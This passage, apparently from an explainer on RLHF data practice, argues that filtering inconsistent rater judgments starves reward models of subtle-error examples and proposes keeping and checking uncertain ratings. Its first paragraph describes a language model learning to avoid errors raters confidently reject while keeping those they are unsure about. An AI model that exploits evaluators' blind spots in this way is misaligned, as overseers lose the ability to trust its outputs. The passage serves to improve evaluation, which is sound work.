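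In training, the same filter would leave the reward model with many examples of obvious errors and few of subtle ones. A language model trained with that reward model could learn to avoid the errors that raters confidently reject but keep making the ones they are unsure about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that filtering "may discard valid signal along with noise". It suggests having the reward model treat inconsistent items as uncertain instead, so that developers can train more cautiously on them.

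A safer rule for benchmarks is to keep every answer, with all its accuracy and confidence ratings, until someone has checked the ones raters were unsure about against a source. If there are too many to check, the developer can check a random sample and estimate the error rate for the rest. The developer should then report results separately for answers that raters were confident about and answers they were unsure about, so that readers can see whether a model has improved on the errors that people find hard to judge or only on those they already caught.
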